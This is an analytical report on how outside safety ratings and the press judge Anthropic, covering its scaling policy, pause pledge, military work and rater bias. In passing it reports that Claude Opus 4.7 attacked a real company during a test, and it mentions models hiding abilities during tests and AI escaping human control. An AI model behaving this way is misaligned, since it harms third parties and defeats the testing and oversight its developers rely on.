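FLI recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. In version 3.0 of the RSP, which Anthropic has since revised four times, one threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The company doesn't define how much help is significant.

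Anthropic does set a numerical threshold for AI research, which a model crosses if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.7 fell short partly because the company had measured no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. It also relied on its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to staff, watched how they worked, and judged that the model couldn't replace senior researchers.

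Vague thresholds don't always lead to lenient decisions. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had crossed the lower biological threshold, and it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. But outsiders couldn't have predicted that from the policy, and they would have struggled to challenge a decision not to apply the safeguards.

Anthropic's old pledge to pause has also become conditional. The company now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. It makes no promise to delay if several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely case.

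One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The retreat can't be the only thing that weakened them, because Stelling and colleagues had already found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors in frameworks written before version 3.0.

### Military work

Anthropic took up defence work early. In November 2024 it began offering Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. It later gave up the contract rather than allow unrestricted use of Claude, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

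FLI's reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". They pointed to a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The *Washington Post* reported that Claude may have been used in the targeting as part of a military system called Maven. When FLI collected its evidence, Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied this, and the American military was still investigating.

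The reported link is weaker evidence than the missing audit, because nobody has publicly established what Claude did. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he didn't know how the military had used Claude. He added that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", since a human made the final decision. His answer supports the narrower criticism that Anthropic may be unable to tell whether its model contributed to a lethal mistake.

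Despite these criticisms, Anthropic got a B- in current harms, the best grade of the nine companies. Reviewers credited its benchmark results and its limits on domestic surveillance.

### No adequate plan for losing control

FLI's reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". The three companies scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

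One reviewer also questioned Anthropic's extensive work on interpretability, which means examining a model's internal workings to find out what it is doing. The reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention". This is partly right, because a tool that reveals a model's hidden aims protects people only if the company then holds the model back, and Anthropic has weakened its promise to do that. But a company can't respond to a danger it hasn't noticed, so detection is still valuable.

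Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. In November 2026 a coalition made the same charge against Anthropic alone. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the coalition's statement as saying that Anthropic warns such AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first".

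### Which failings are Anthropic's own?

| Criticism | Companies it applies to |
|---|---|
| No independent review of the company's own tests | All nine |
| No human uplift trial for the flagship model | All nine |
| No adequate plan for existential safety | All nine |
| Too few quantitative thresholds | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta; four others have no framework |
| Weakened pledge to pause | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta |
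| Military work | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral |

Two criticisms are more specific to Anthropic. It used fewer outside testers than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, and it is the only company whose military work the reviewers explicitly weighed. The second criticism may be slightly unfair. FLI notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military use, and that xAI offers its models to the military "without ideological constraints".

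### How much existential safety lowers the total

FLI's total is the average of six domain scores, so Anthropic's 2.66 means that its scores add up to about 15.96. Its grade for existential safety was a D+. If FLI still rounds down, as it appeared to in earlier editions, the score behind that grade was at least 1.3 and less than 1.7. Taking it out and averaging the other five gives a range:

(15.96 − 1.7) ÷ 5 = 2.85

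(15.96 − 1.3) ÷ 5 = 2.93

The same calculation works for the other two leading companies.

| Company | Published total | Existential safety | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | D+ (1.3 to 1.7) | 2.85 to 2.93 (B-) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | D+ (1.3 to 1.7) | 2.40 to 2.48 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | D (1.0 to 1.3) | 2.15 to 2.21 (C) |

If existential safety were left out, Anthropic and OpenAI would each move up one grade, and the order would stay the same. But existential safety explains only part of Anthropic's low grade, since its other five domains average less than a B. Even an A (4.0) for existential safety would have raised its total only to between 3.04 and 3.11, a B.

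A firm choosing a customer service model could reasonably leave this domain out, but a legislator preparing for self-improving AI should look at it first.

### Is the standard fair?

SaferAI's peer ceiling is the score a company would get by matching its best competitor on every criterion. Stelling and colleagues put the ceiling at 51% in their summary and 54% in their table of results, and Anthropic scored 34%. Anthropic could therefore have earned 17 to 20 of the 66 points it missed by adopting commitments that other companies had already put in writing. This is a partial answer to anyone who defends Anthropic's C+ as a good result against an impossible standard.

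FLI's domain grades give less support to that reply. Anthropic already leads five of the six domains, and matching OpenAI's score in the sixth, risk assessment, would raise its total to 2.73 at most. But competitors do better on some individual practices, which the domain grades don't show. Google DeepMind, for example, puts hidden watermarks in AI-generated text and images, while FLI found no watermarking at Anthropic. Anthropic has shown that it can run uplift trials.

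An independent audit is also feasible, although no competitor has one. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the state's rules on safety frameworks. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist to review its risk reports. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

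Other problems have no known solution that Anthropic could copy. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the RSP, quotes the research organisation RAND in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). RAND says the security needed to protect a model's weights from the most capable governments is "currently not possible". There is also no known way to keep control of AI that is much more capable than people. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly describe open research questions where their frameworks should set out safeguards.

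The field's youth is a weaker excuse for low grades than it seems. Aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes, and Stelling and colleagues give three reasons AI developers may not get that chance: some harms could be irreversible, dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards do, and a model might hide its abilities during tests. AI developers therefore have reason to prepare earlier than airlines did.

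The objection is strongest against the demand for numbers. An aviation regulator can estimate the chance of a crash from millions of flights, but AI developers have no record of catastrophes to work from. A company that promised to keep the yearly risk below 1% might therefore be guessing. It could still set numerical limits on things it can measure, such as how often users get past its safeguards.

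Whether a low grade is fair on the unsolved problems depends on how readers use it. A D+ is harsh as a judgement of effort, because Anthropic has had the best score for existential safety in every edition, but reasonable as a judgement of whether the company could control a system smarter than its own staff. FLI's panel also holds companies responsible for going ahead without a solution, and wants them to treat the promise to pause as binding whatever their competitors do.

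### Anthropic's case for its revised policy

Anthropic rejects that last demand, arguing that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

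Karnofsky adds two arguments from his work at the company. The first is that the old goals were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and the old policy would then have required protection against government-backed hackers. He saw no way to build that in time without something close to a pause, possibly for years. He thinks the policy did succeed in making Anthropic's models harder to misuse for biological and chemical weapons, because that goal was ambitious but achievable.

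Second, he argues that the pledge distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had promised to pause unilaterally.

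His second argument also supports the reviewers' call for an independent audit. Dropping the pledge removes one reason to play down a model's abilities, but a company that wants to sell the model still has others.

Williams and Freund largely accept the argument about competition, but they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own without falling far behind. For example, it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required its board to approve the release of very capable models. They also argue that a company that blames competition should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more of this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing policy proposals on the speed of AI research, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for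 legislation.

Anthropic has replaced the old requirements with a published list of safety goals and target dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. That is a real achievement if the system works as described, but Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

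Anthropic has also held back a model without a binding promise to do so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up. The delay is six weeks, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), and Amodei said he could extend it in January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the pause came as Anthropic faced growing criticism from people who work on AI safety.

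The delay shows that Anthropic will accept some commercial cost for safety. But a six-week delay costs much less than stopping development, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends. The delay is also consistent with Karnofsky's February prediction that no leading company would slow development significantly because of a policy like the RSP.

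## How has the press used the ratings?

Reporters have mostly used the ratings to show that AI companies as a group are doing badly on safety. Of 20 headlines about the ratings since October 2024, 13 led with the industry's poor results. Only two said that Anthropic came first, and both added that the grades were low. Reporters have often questioned Anthropic's reputation for safety, but the stories found in searches relied on critics, former staff and legal experts instead of ratings.

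### What the headlines led with

The 20 reports are news stories that web and news searches for the ratings returned in December 2026. They are not a complete list or a random sample. Half cover FLI's December 2025 edition, but none come from the *New York Times* or the *Financial Times*, which FLI names among the outlets that featured that edition. The counts describe only these headlines, and the proportions across the press could be quite different.

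None of the 20 is about AI Lab Watch. A separate search for coverage of it found Stein-Perlman's announcement, other forum posts and copies of the site, but no news stories.

Many headlines echoed FLI's wording. In July 2025 FLI called the industry "fundamentally unprepared for its own stated goals", and "unprepared" appeared in The Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025), City AM's *AI giants ‘fundamentally unprepared’ for dangers of human level intelligence* and, six days later, Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025).

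The same thing happened in December 2025, when FLI announced the next edition in a press release titled *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). "Falling short" then appeared in the headlines *Leading AI companies' safety practices are falling short, new report says* (NBC News Clone, copied from NBC News), *Top AI Companies Are Falling Short on Safety* (Mousicos, 2025) and *AI Companies Falling Short of Global Safety Standards, Study Finds* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Scripps News used "structurally unprepared", another of FLI's phrases. The press release's full title also said that the top performers were widening the gap, but no December headline in the sample repeated that.

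FLI wants binding rules for AI, and its president, Max Tegmark, gave reporters quotes that suited a story about the whole industry. He told both NBC News and Tech Brew, in *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025), that the United States regulates AI less than sandwiches. He made the same comparison with restaurants in a Reuters story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025).

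Two headlines about the July 2026 edition also led with poor results. eWeek published *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), and Brazil's Estado de Minas ran a story from the news agency AFP under the headline *Indústria global de IA não atende padrões de segurança, alerta relatório* (2026).

Of seven other headlines, two focused on the worst performers. These were Kulp's (2025) *It's 'kind of jarring'*, in Fortune, and The Independent's *'Most harmful' AI revealed in new safety study*. Two led with weakened pledges, one from Axios and the other KUNR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an item from the public radio programme Here & Now. The remaining three led with the ranking. Jain's (2025) *Anthropic, OpenAI Lead New AI Safety Index* and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* named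 the leaders, but *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025), The Star's reprint of a Los Angeles Times story by Lee (2025), didn't name the top company.

In the table, "low grades" includes any headline about the industry's general failings.

| Date | Report | Headline | Leads with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | Chow, TIME | Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds | Low grades |
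| 17 July 2025 | The Guardian | AI firms 'unprepared' for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns | Low grades |
| 17 July 2025 | City AM | AI giants 'fundamentally unprepared' for dangers of human level intelligence | Low grades |
| 18 July 2025 | Semafor | Report: AI risk management practices are severely lacking | Low grades |
| 23 July 2025 | Semafor | AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue | Low grades |
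| 3 December 2025 | Jain, Stocktwits | Anthropic, OpenAI Lead New AI Safety Index But Grades Signal 'Not Enough' … | Ranking |
| 4 December 2025 | Reuters, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows | Low grades |
| 4 December 2025 | Mousicos, Tech.co | Report: Top AI Companies Are Falling Short on Safety | Low grades |
| 5 December 2025 | Tech Brew | AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card | Low grades |
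| 5 December 2025 | Kulp, Fortune | … AI labs like Meta, Deepseek, and Xai earned some of the worst grades … | Worst performers |
| 5 December 2025 | Lee, Los Angeles Times, in The Star | A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity | Ranking |
| December 2025 | NBC News, in NBC News Clone | Leading AI companies' safety practices are falling short, new report says | Low grades |
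| December 2025 | The Independent | 'Most harmful' AI revealed in new safety study | Worst performers |
| December 2025 | Scripps News | AI safety report warns industry is structurally unprepared for rising risks | Low grades |
| December 2025 | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | AI Companies Falling Short of Global Safety Standards, Study Finds | Low grades |
| 7 July 2026 | Axios | AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow | Weakened pledges |
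| 7 July 2026 | Here & Now, on KUNR | Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds | Weakened pledges |
| 7 July 2026 | AFP, in Estado de Minas | Global AI industry does not meet safety standards, report warns (translated) | Low grades |
| July 2026 | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index … (goes on to say that nobody got more than a C+) | Ranking |
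| 9 August 2026 | eWeek | No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index | Low grades |

### The same result in different stories

Headlines about the ratings can help or hurt Anthropic even when its grade stays the same. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in December 2025 that AI companies were falling short, and in July 2026 that Anthropic topped the Index, though Anthropic's score had only moved from 2.67 to 2.66. The July story seems to draw on an AFP report that also opened with Anthropic's first place. Estado de Minas ran that AFP report under a headline about the industry's failure.

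Tech Brew and Fortune published almost the same article by Patrick Kulp on the same day. Tech Brew's headline was about poor marks for AI labs in general. Fortune's named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having some of the worst grades possible for existential safety, above a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg. Fortune's headline was accurate, since all three got an F, but someone who saw only that headline would have had no reason to suspect that Anthropic got a D in the same domain.

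The Philadelphia Inquirer ran a Reuters story that gave nearly the opposite impression. It listed Anthropic first among companies whose practices were "far short of emerging global standards" and left out the ranking and grades. Including Anthropic was fair, but readers couldn't have learned from the story that reviewers thought it had done better than the others.

Semafor covered the July 2025 results twice. Its first story said that even companies "touting AI safety like Anthropic" lacked strong risk management. This challenged Anthropic's reputation, but the story didn't mention that Anthropic had the highest score. Five days later, Semafor's Flagship newsletter gave a less dramatic and much more informative account. It reported that Anthropic had come first in both ratings, with a C+ and 35 out of 100, and called this "damning with faint praise".

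TIME has probably followed the ratings more closely than any other outlet in the sample. Chow's 2024 article opened with xAI as "the worst offender" and said further down that Anthropic "led the pack" with a "moderate" 2.2 out of 5. That December, TIME reported that Anthropic ranked highest in the first FLI Index, with a C. It saw room for improvement "among even the industry's safest players", a phrase that repeats Anthropic's reputation for safety while correcting it.

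The July 2025 article in Time did more damage. It reported that Anthropic's score from SaferAI, though still the highest, had fallen since October, and attributed the fall to a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to have protections against insider threats in place by the time it released models of that calibre. "That's very bad process," said Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder. Time also mentioned that SaferAI had changed its method, which makes the fall in score weak evidence. But readers could judge the dropped commitment without understanding SaferAI's scale.

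Axios's report on the July 2026 edition also led with the companies' conduct, saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. It also gave Anthropic's rank and grade. Here & Now led with the same point that day, but its guest was Ina Fried, Axios's chief technology correspondent, so the two headlines don't reflect separate judgements about what mattered in the Index. KUNR's short text for the item named Anthropic among the companies "moving the goalposts" and said that no company had scored above a C+, but it didn't say that Anthropic had received that grade.

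A good rank can even strengthen criticism of a company. In an independent newsletter published two days after the July 2026 edition, Krishan contrasted Anthropic's first place with the reported use of its technology in the strike on the girls' school in Minab, Iran. Krishan also interviewed Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the Index. Nong pointed out that Anthropic's red lines cover certain uses of its models, such as fully autonomous weapons, but not outcomes. "Even if Claude actually made a mistake there," Nong said, "it's not against the red lines." The rating gave Krishan a starting point for a specific question about Anthropic's conduct, which the grade alone could not have answered.

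At least nine of the 20 stories gave both Anthropic's rank and its overall grade or score: those by Chow, Jain, The Guardian, Semafor's Flagship newsletter, NBC News, Axios, AFP and eWeek, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's July story. The Independent's text gave the order of the companies but not their overall grades. No headline in the sample reported only Anthropic's first place, although the chart site Voronoi, outside the sample, used the headline "Anthropic Scores Best in AI Safety Report".

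### Mistakes, methods and motives

Some of the stories got the results wrong. Jain's report for Stocktwits, a site for retail investors, appeared early on the morning the December 2025 edition came out, but its grades match the previous edition. It listed OpenAI's grade as a C when the new grade was a C+, and its headline said DeepSeek and Zhipu had received Fs when both had moved up to a D. It listed Anthropic's C+ correctly only because that grade was the same in both editions.

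MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East ranked DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth in July 2026, although by its own figures only Mistral had scored lower than DeepSeek. It also printed OpenAI's score of 2.54 for risk assessment, a useful number that FLI's report leaves out. Krishan wrote that none of the nine companies runs human uplift trials, but the finding covered only their flagship models.

The Independent made a different kind of mistake by using "most harmful" in its headline, a phrase that doesn't appear in the article itself. FLI's reviewers grade how companies manage risk, not how much harm each company's AI has done.

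TIME corrected Chow's article on a similar point, explaining that SaferAI had assessed the companies' red teaming (their efforts to find flaws in their own models) but had not done any itself. A reader who thinks the raters attacked the models will take a low score as much stronger evidence of danger than a review of company documents can provide.

Axios explained the method and the rater's outlook more fully than most. It described the reviewers, the indicators and the survey, said which companies hadn't answered, and told readers that FLI has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. It also carried Mistral's objection to the Index. Other outlets supplied parts of this:

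- Semafor explained what 0% and 100% mean on SaferAI's scale.
- The Guardian said that FLI campaigns for safer technology and named the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin as the donor whose gift lets it operate independently.
- Chow named SaferAI's main funders, the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn.
- Time mentioned FLI's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training large AI models.

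According to the copy on NBC News Clone, NBC News disclosed that its reporter held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received money from FLI. NBC News said the centre had no input into the reporting. A reader can't tell whether the link affected the story, but the story gave Anthropic's rank and grade and quoted statements from OpenAI and Google.

These stories mostly lack comment from Anthropic, the top-ranked company. It didn't respond to TIME about the first FLI Index, and it didn't immediately respond to TIME in July 2025 or to Reuters that December, so readers of those articles didn't learn whether it accepted its grade. Google DeepMind, which scored low, told TIME and The Guardian in July 2025 that the ratings left out some of its safety work.

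### Stories about Anthropic between editions

Most of the 20 reports came out within about a week of the rating they covered. The main exception is eWeek's, which came out a month after the July 2026 edition. A harder test is whether reporters cite a rating when the news is about Anthropic and its reputation is part of the story. In a small set of examples from 2026, none cited a rating in the passages about Anthropic's reputation.

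In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, called the change one of the most dramatic policy shifts in the industry. It introduced Anthropic as a company that "for years billed itself as a safer alternative" to its rivals, without mentioning a safety grade.

Other coverage of the same decision cited an individual expert, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. She said that Anthropic had always fallen short of its safety-first reputation because it worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from today's models. A reporter could have checked this against the FLI Index, which has a domain for current harms. Anthropic had led that domain in December, which complicates Khlaaf's criticism, but its score was lower than in July, which partly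 supports it.

A week later, the press was covering Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the dispute had bolstered Anthropic's "reputation as a safety-minded AI developer". It quoted Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who applauded the company for standing up to the government. It also reported a surge of downloads that made Claude the most popular iPhone app.

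A rating would be most useful at moments like Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. The refusal was evidence that the company would give up money for a principle, but it didn't show how well the company tests its models or protects their weights. It still improved Anthropic's reputation for safety in general. The Future of Life Institute had published its latest rating of the company, a C+, three months earlier.

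The third occasion was Anthropic's stock market debut in November. A search for news articles naming the Index from September 2026 onwards returned only two, both about the debut: NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) and Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a profile in Fortune. NPR wrote that the company had "cultivated an image as an AI safety pioneer" and tested that image by interviewing legal and policy scholars. Nolan relied on former employees and on critics such as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

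The Center for AI Safety had also challenged Anthropic's safety branding the day before the debut. Its announcement opened with a coalition's criticism of what Anthropic was building and didn't cite the company's grades.

These stories are too few to show that reporters never use ratings between editions, and none is about an accident or security failure involving Anthropic's models. They also don't show that reporters took Anthropic's reputation on trust, since Bloomberg, NPR and Fortune all presented it as the company's description of itself, and NPR and Fortune looked for people who would dispute it.

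NPR's reporting showed how one of Anthropic's safeguards could fail, which the company's B for governance doesn't reveal. Both FLI's reviewers and SaferAI gave Anthropic credit for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors. NPR reported that Anthropic can dissolve the trust if all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, described how founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a risky model. Including the grade would have let readers compare Anthropic with OpenAI, which got a C.

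Reporters may have practical reasons for leaving the ratings out. By November, the evidence behind the July grades was more than five months old, and Anthropic had received a C+ in three editions in a row, so there was little new to report. A former employee willing to criticise the company makes a better story. FLI's staff, however, do use journalists' work as evidence, and both AFP and Krishan mentioned the Pentagon dispute in their stories about the Index.

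## How far can the ratings themselves be trusted?

The ratings are fairly good evidence of what AI companies publish and promise, but weaker evidence of what they do. When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) graded Anthropic in July 2026, the evidence it used on risk assessment was about the model Claude Opus 4.7. Weeks later, Anthropic discovered that Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company during a test. FLI's reviewers couldn't have known, because Anthropic hadn't noticed. The raters also have opinions and financial ties readers should know about, though these probably explain little of Anthropic's lead.

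### Grading what companies publish

A rating has disclosure bias when it rewards what a company publishes rather than what it does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI may underrate a company that has strong practices but publishes little, and overrate one that promises a lot but doesn't follow through. They say outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits.

They partly defend the first error. SaferAI's researchers think companies should publicly document the practices its criteria cover, so they think a company that keeps quiet about them deserves to lose marks. That makes sense for judging whether outsiders can hold a company to its word, but it is less helpful for judging how safe the company is.

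xAI shows how the second error can arise. It had committed to sharing its test results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's hacking abilities also exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and xAI removed those thresholds from the final version a month later. SaferAI scores only the text of a framework, so a company loses no marks for breaking a promise that is still in it. The effect on xAI's rating was probably small, since it scored only 16%, but a company with a better-written framework could be much further from its score.

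A company can also keep a promise that is worth little. SaferAI gives credit for setting a danger threshold even if the company sets it too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It also gives credit for promising an outside audit even if the company then hires an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) considers more than companies' promises, but it often has only the company's own account of the rest. Its July 2026 grading sheets list the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented", and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still in progress. FLI attributes Anthropic's entry to the company's own survey response. Meta, which got a lower grade than OpenAI in every domain, may have done more to implement its framework, or it may have described its progress more generously.

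Candid answers can hurt a company's rating. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and the admission appears in the grading sheet. FLI's first report shows that Zhipu AI answered several survey questions in 2024 with "Not convenient to disclose". Zhipu still avoided the penalty for companies that didn't take part.

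Disclosure bias probably helps Anthropic, which publishes more than most of its competitors. If the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had left information sharing out of its July 2026 ratings, Anthropic would still have come first, with an average of about 2.5 against about 2.2 for OpenAI. But leaving out that domain removes only part of the bias, because reviewers rely on company documents in the other five too. FLI also warns that its focus on documented practices may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture.

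### Does Anthropic's reputation affect its grades?

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) know which company they are grading because the grading sheets have a company's name at the top of each column. For the first edition, FLI also encouraged them to use "additional insights" beyond the evidence it had collected. Experts can therefore correct a misleading company document, but whatever they have heard about the company can also influence its grade. SaferAI's researchers and Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch also knew whose practices they were scoring.

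None of the three raters describes a blind test, in which reviewers would grade the same evidence with the companies' names removed, or publishes how much its reviewers disagreed. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, and SaferAI's researchers revised their scores until few disagreements remained, then published only the result. The study of White House commitments does report that its two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of its yes-or-no items, which leave less room for opinion than letter grades for a whole domain.

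Berg and colleagues found a halo effect in ratings of corporate social responsibility, where a good general impression of a company raises its marks on particular points. This gives some reason to worry that AI safety ratings have the same bias.

Bias from Anthropic's reputation would have to be large to explain its first place in the FLI Index. In July 2026 it led OpenAI by 0.38 points, and one grade step, such as from B- to B, is worth about 0.33. If every reviewer had graded Anthropic one step too high in every domain and graded OpenAI correctly, Anthropic's true score would be about 2.33, which is still a C+ and still slightly above OpenAI's 2.28. SaferAI's ranking is more fragile because Anthropic led by only one point, but readers can check SaferAI's published reasoning for favouritism.

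There is also some evidence against a strong halo. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic grades from B+ to D+ in the same edition, and a strong general impression would probably have made those grades more alike. Anthropic also does well on tests that don't depend on reviewers' opinions. The institute reports average scores on six safety benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, where lower is better. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 averaged 34.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 42.3. But most of that lead came from one benchmark, which tests whether models refuse dangerous questions about viruses. GPT-5.5 did better on three of the six, including one that measures whether a model lies under pressure.

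A full blind test would be difficult, since any expert on the panel would recognise the Responsible Scaling Policy from its contents. A rater could more easily test single passages, such as what each framework says about pausing development, by removing the names and distinctive terms and seeing whether new reviewers gave the same marks.

### The raters' opinions and financial ties

FLI campaigns for strict rules on AI, and its president, Max Tegmark, invited the reviewers for the first edition. FLI says it chooses reviewers without conflicts of interest, but that doesn't ensure a range of views, and Axios noted that several reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. David Krueger, for example, initiated a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for regulation, and the Index grades companies partly on how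 they lobby on it.

These views probably affect the absolute grades more than the ranking. A reviewer who thought AI was unlikely to escape human control would have little reason to fail a company for lacking a plan to prevent it. But a less worried panel would presumably have raised other companies' grades for existential safety as well as Anthropic's.

Two of the ten indicators on information sharing favour companies that cooperate with FLI or agree with it. One records whether a company answered FLI's survey. The other records whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The AI Safety Newsletter, published by the Center for AI Safety, calls the statement "the new FLI letter". FLI's grading sheet describes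 it as an open letter with a broad coalition of supporters and doesn't mention FLI's own role.

A chief executive's signature on the statement shows an opinion about policy, and a company could test its models carefully and still oppose a ban. One argument for counting the statement anyway is that signing it means taking a public position that could cost the company money.

Neither indicator gave Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI or Google DeepMind. All three companies answered the survey, and nobody in their corporate leadership signed the statement, although six employees at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI did. The indicators may have mattered further down the ranking. Z.ai came fifth with 0.88, just ahead of Alibaba Cloud with 0.87. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. If reviewers weighted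 the ten indicators equally, raising the grade on one from F to A would add 0.07 to a company's total.

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, co-founded FLI and has been one of SaferAI's main funders. Two of the three raters that put Anthropic first therefore have a connection to an early Anthropic investor.

This is a potential conflict of interest, but there is no evidence that Tallinn influenced a grade. Both raters have criticised Anthropic sharply, and SaferAI cut the company's score in 2024. AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman started without funding, gave Anthropic a bigger lead than SaferAI did. Still, the Future of Life Institute doesn't mention Tallinn when it explains its methods, reviewers and limitations in its July 2026 report. In its survey, it asks companies to disclose financial ties to the outsiders who test their models, and it could easily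 meet the same standard.

SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third in its study. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in footnotes, including one beside the overall results, but don't discuss it among the study's limitations. Someone who knows the criteria can help a company write a framework that meets them, whether or not the company becomes any safer.

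G42's scores suggest that any benefit was mostly in governance. It scored 38% in governance, almost twice the median, but was within three points of the median in each of the other three dimensions. Without governance, Meta and Google DeepMind would have overtaken G42, leaving it fifth. Anthropic and OpenAI rank above it either way.

### Companies' objections

Mistral, which came last in July 2026, objected that FLI penalises companies that release their models' weights. It told Axios that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is a risk in itself, and that open models allow independent scrutiny.

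Mistral is right that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts open weights against a company. One indicator in FLI's current harms domain covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. FLI notes that Mistral has released the weights of its most capable models without protection against this. Reviewers criticized Meta for the same reason in 2024, saying that anyone with the weights can easily remove the safeguards. The extra controls that responsible businesses add don't address that concern, because a malicious user wouldn't add them.

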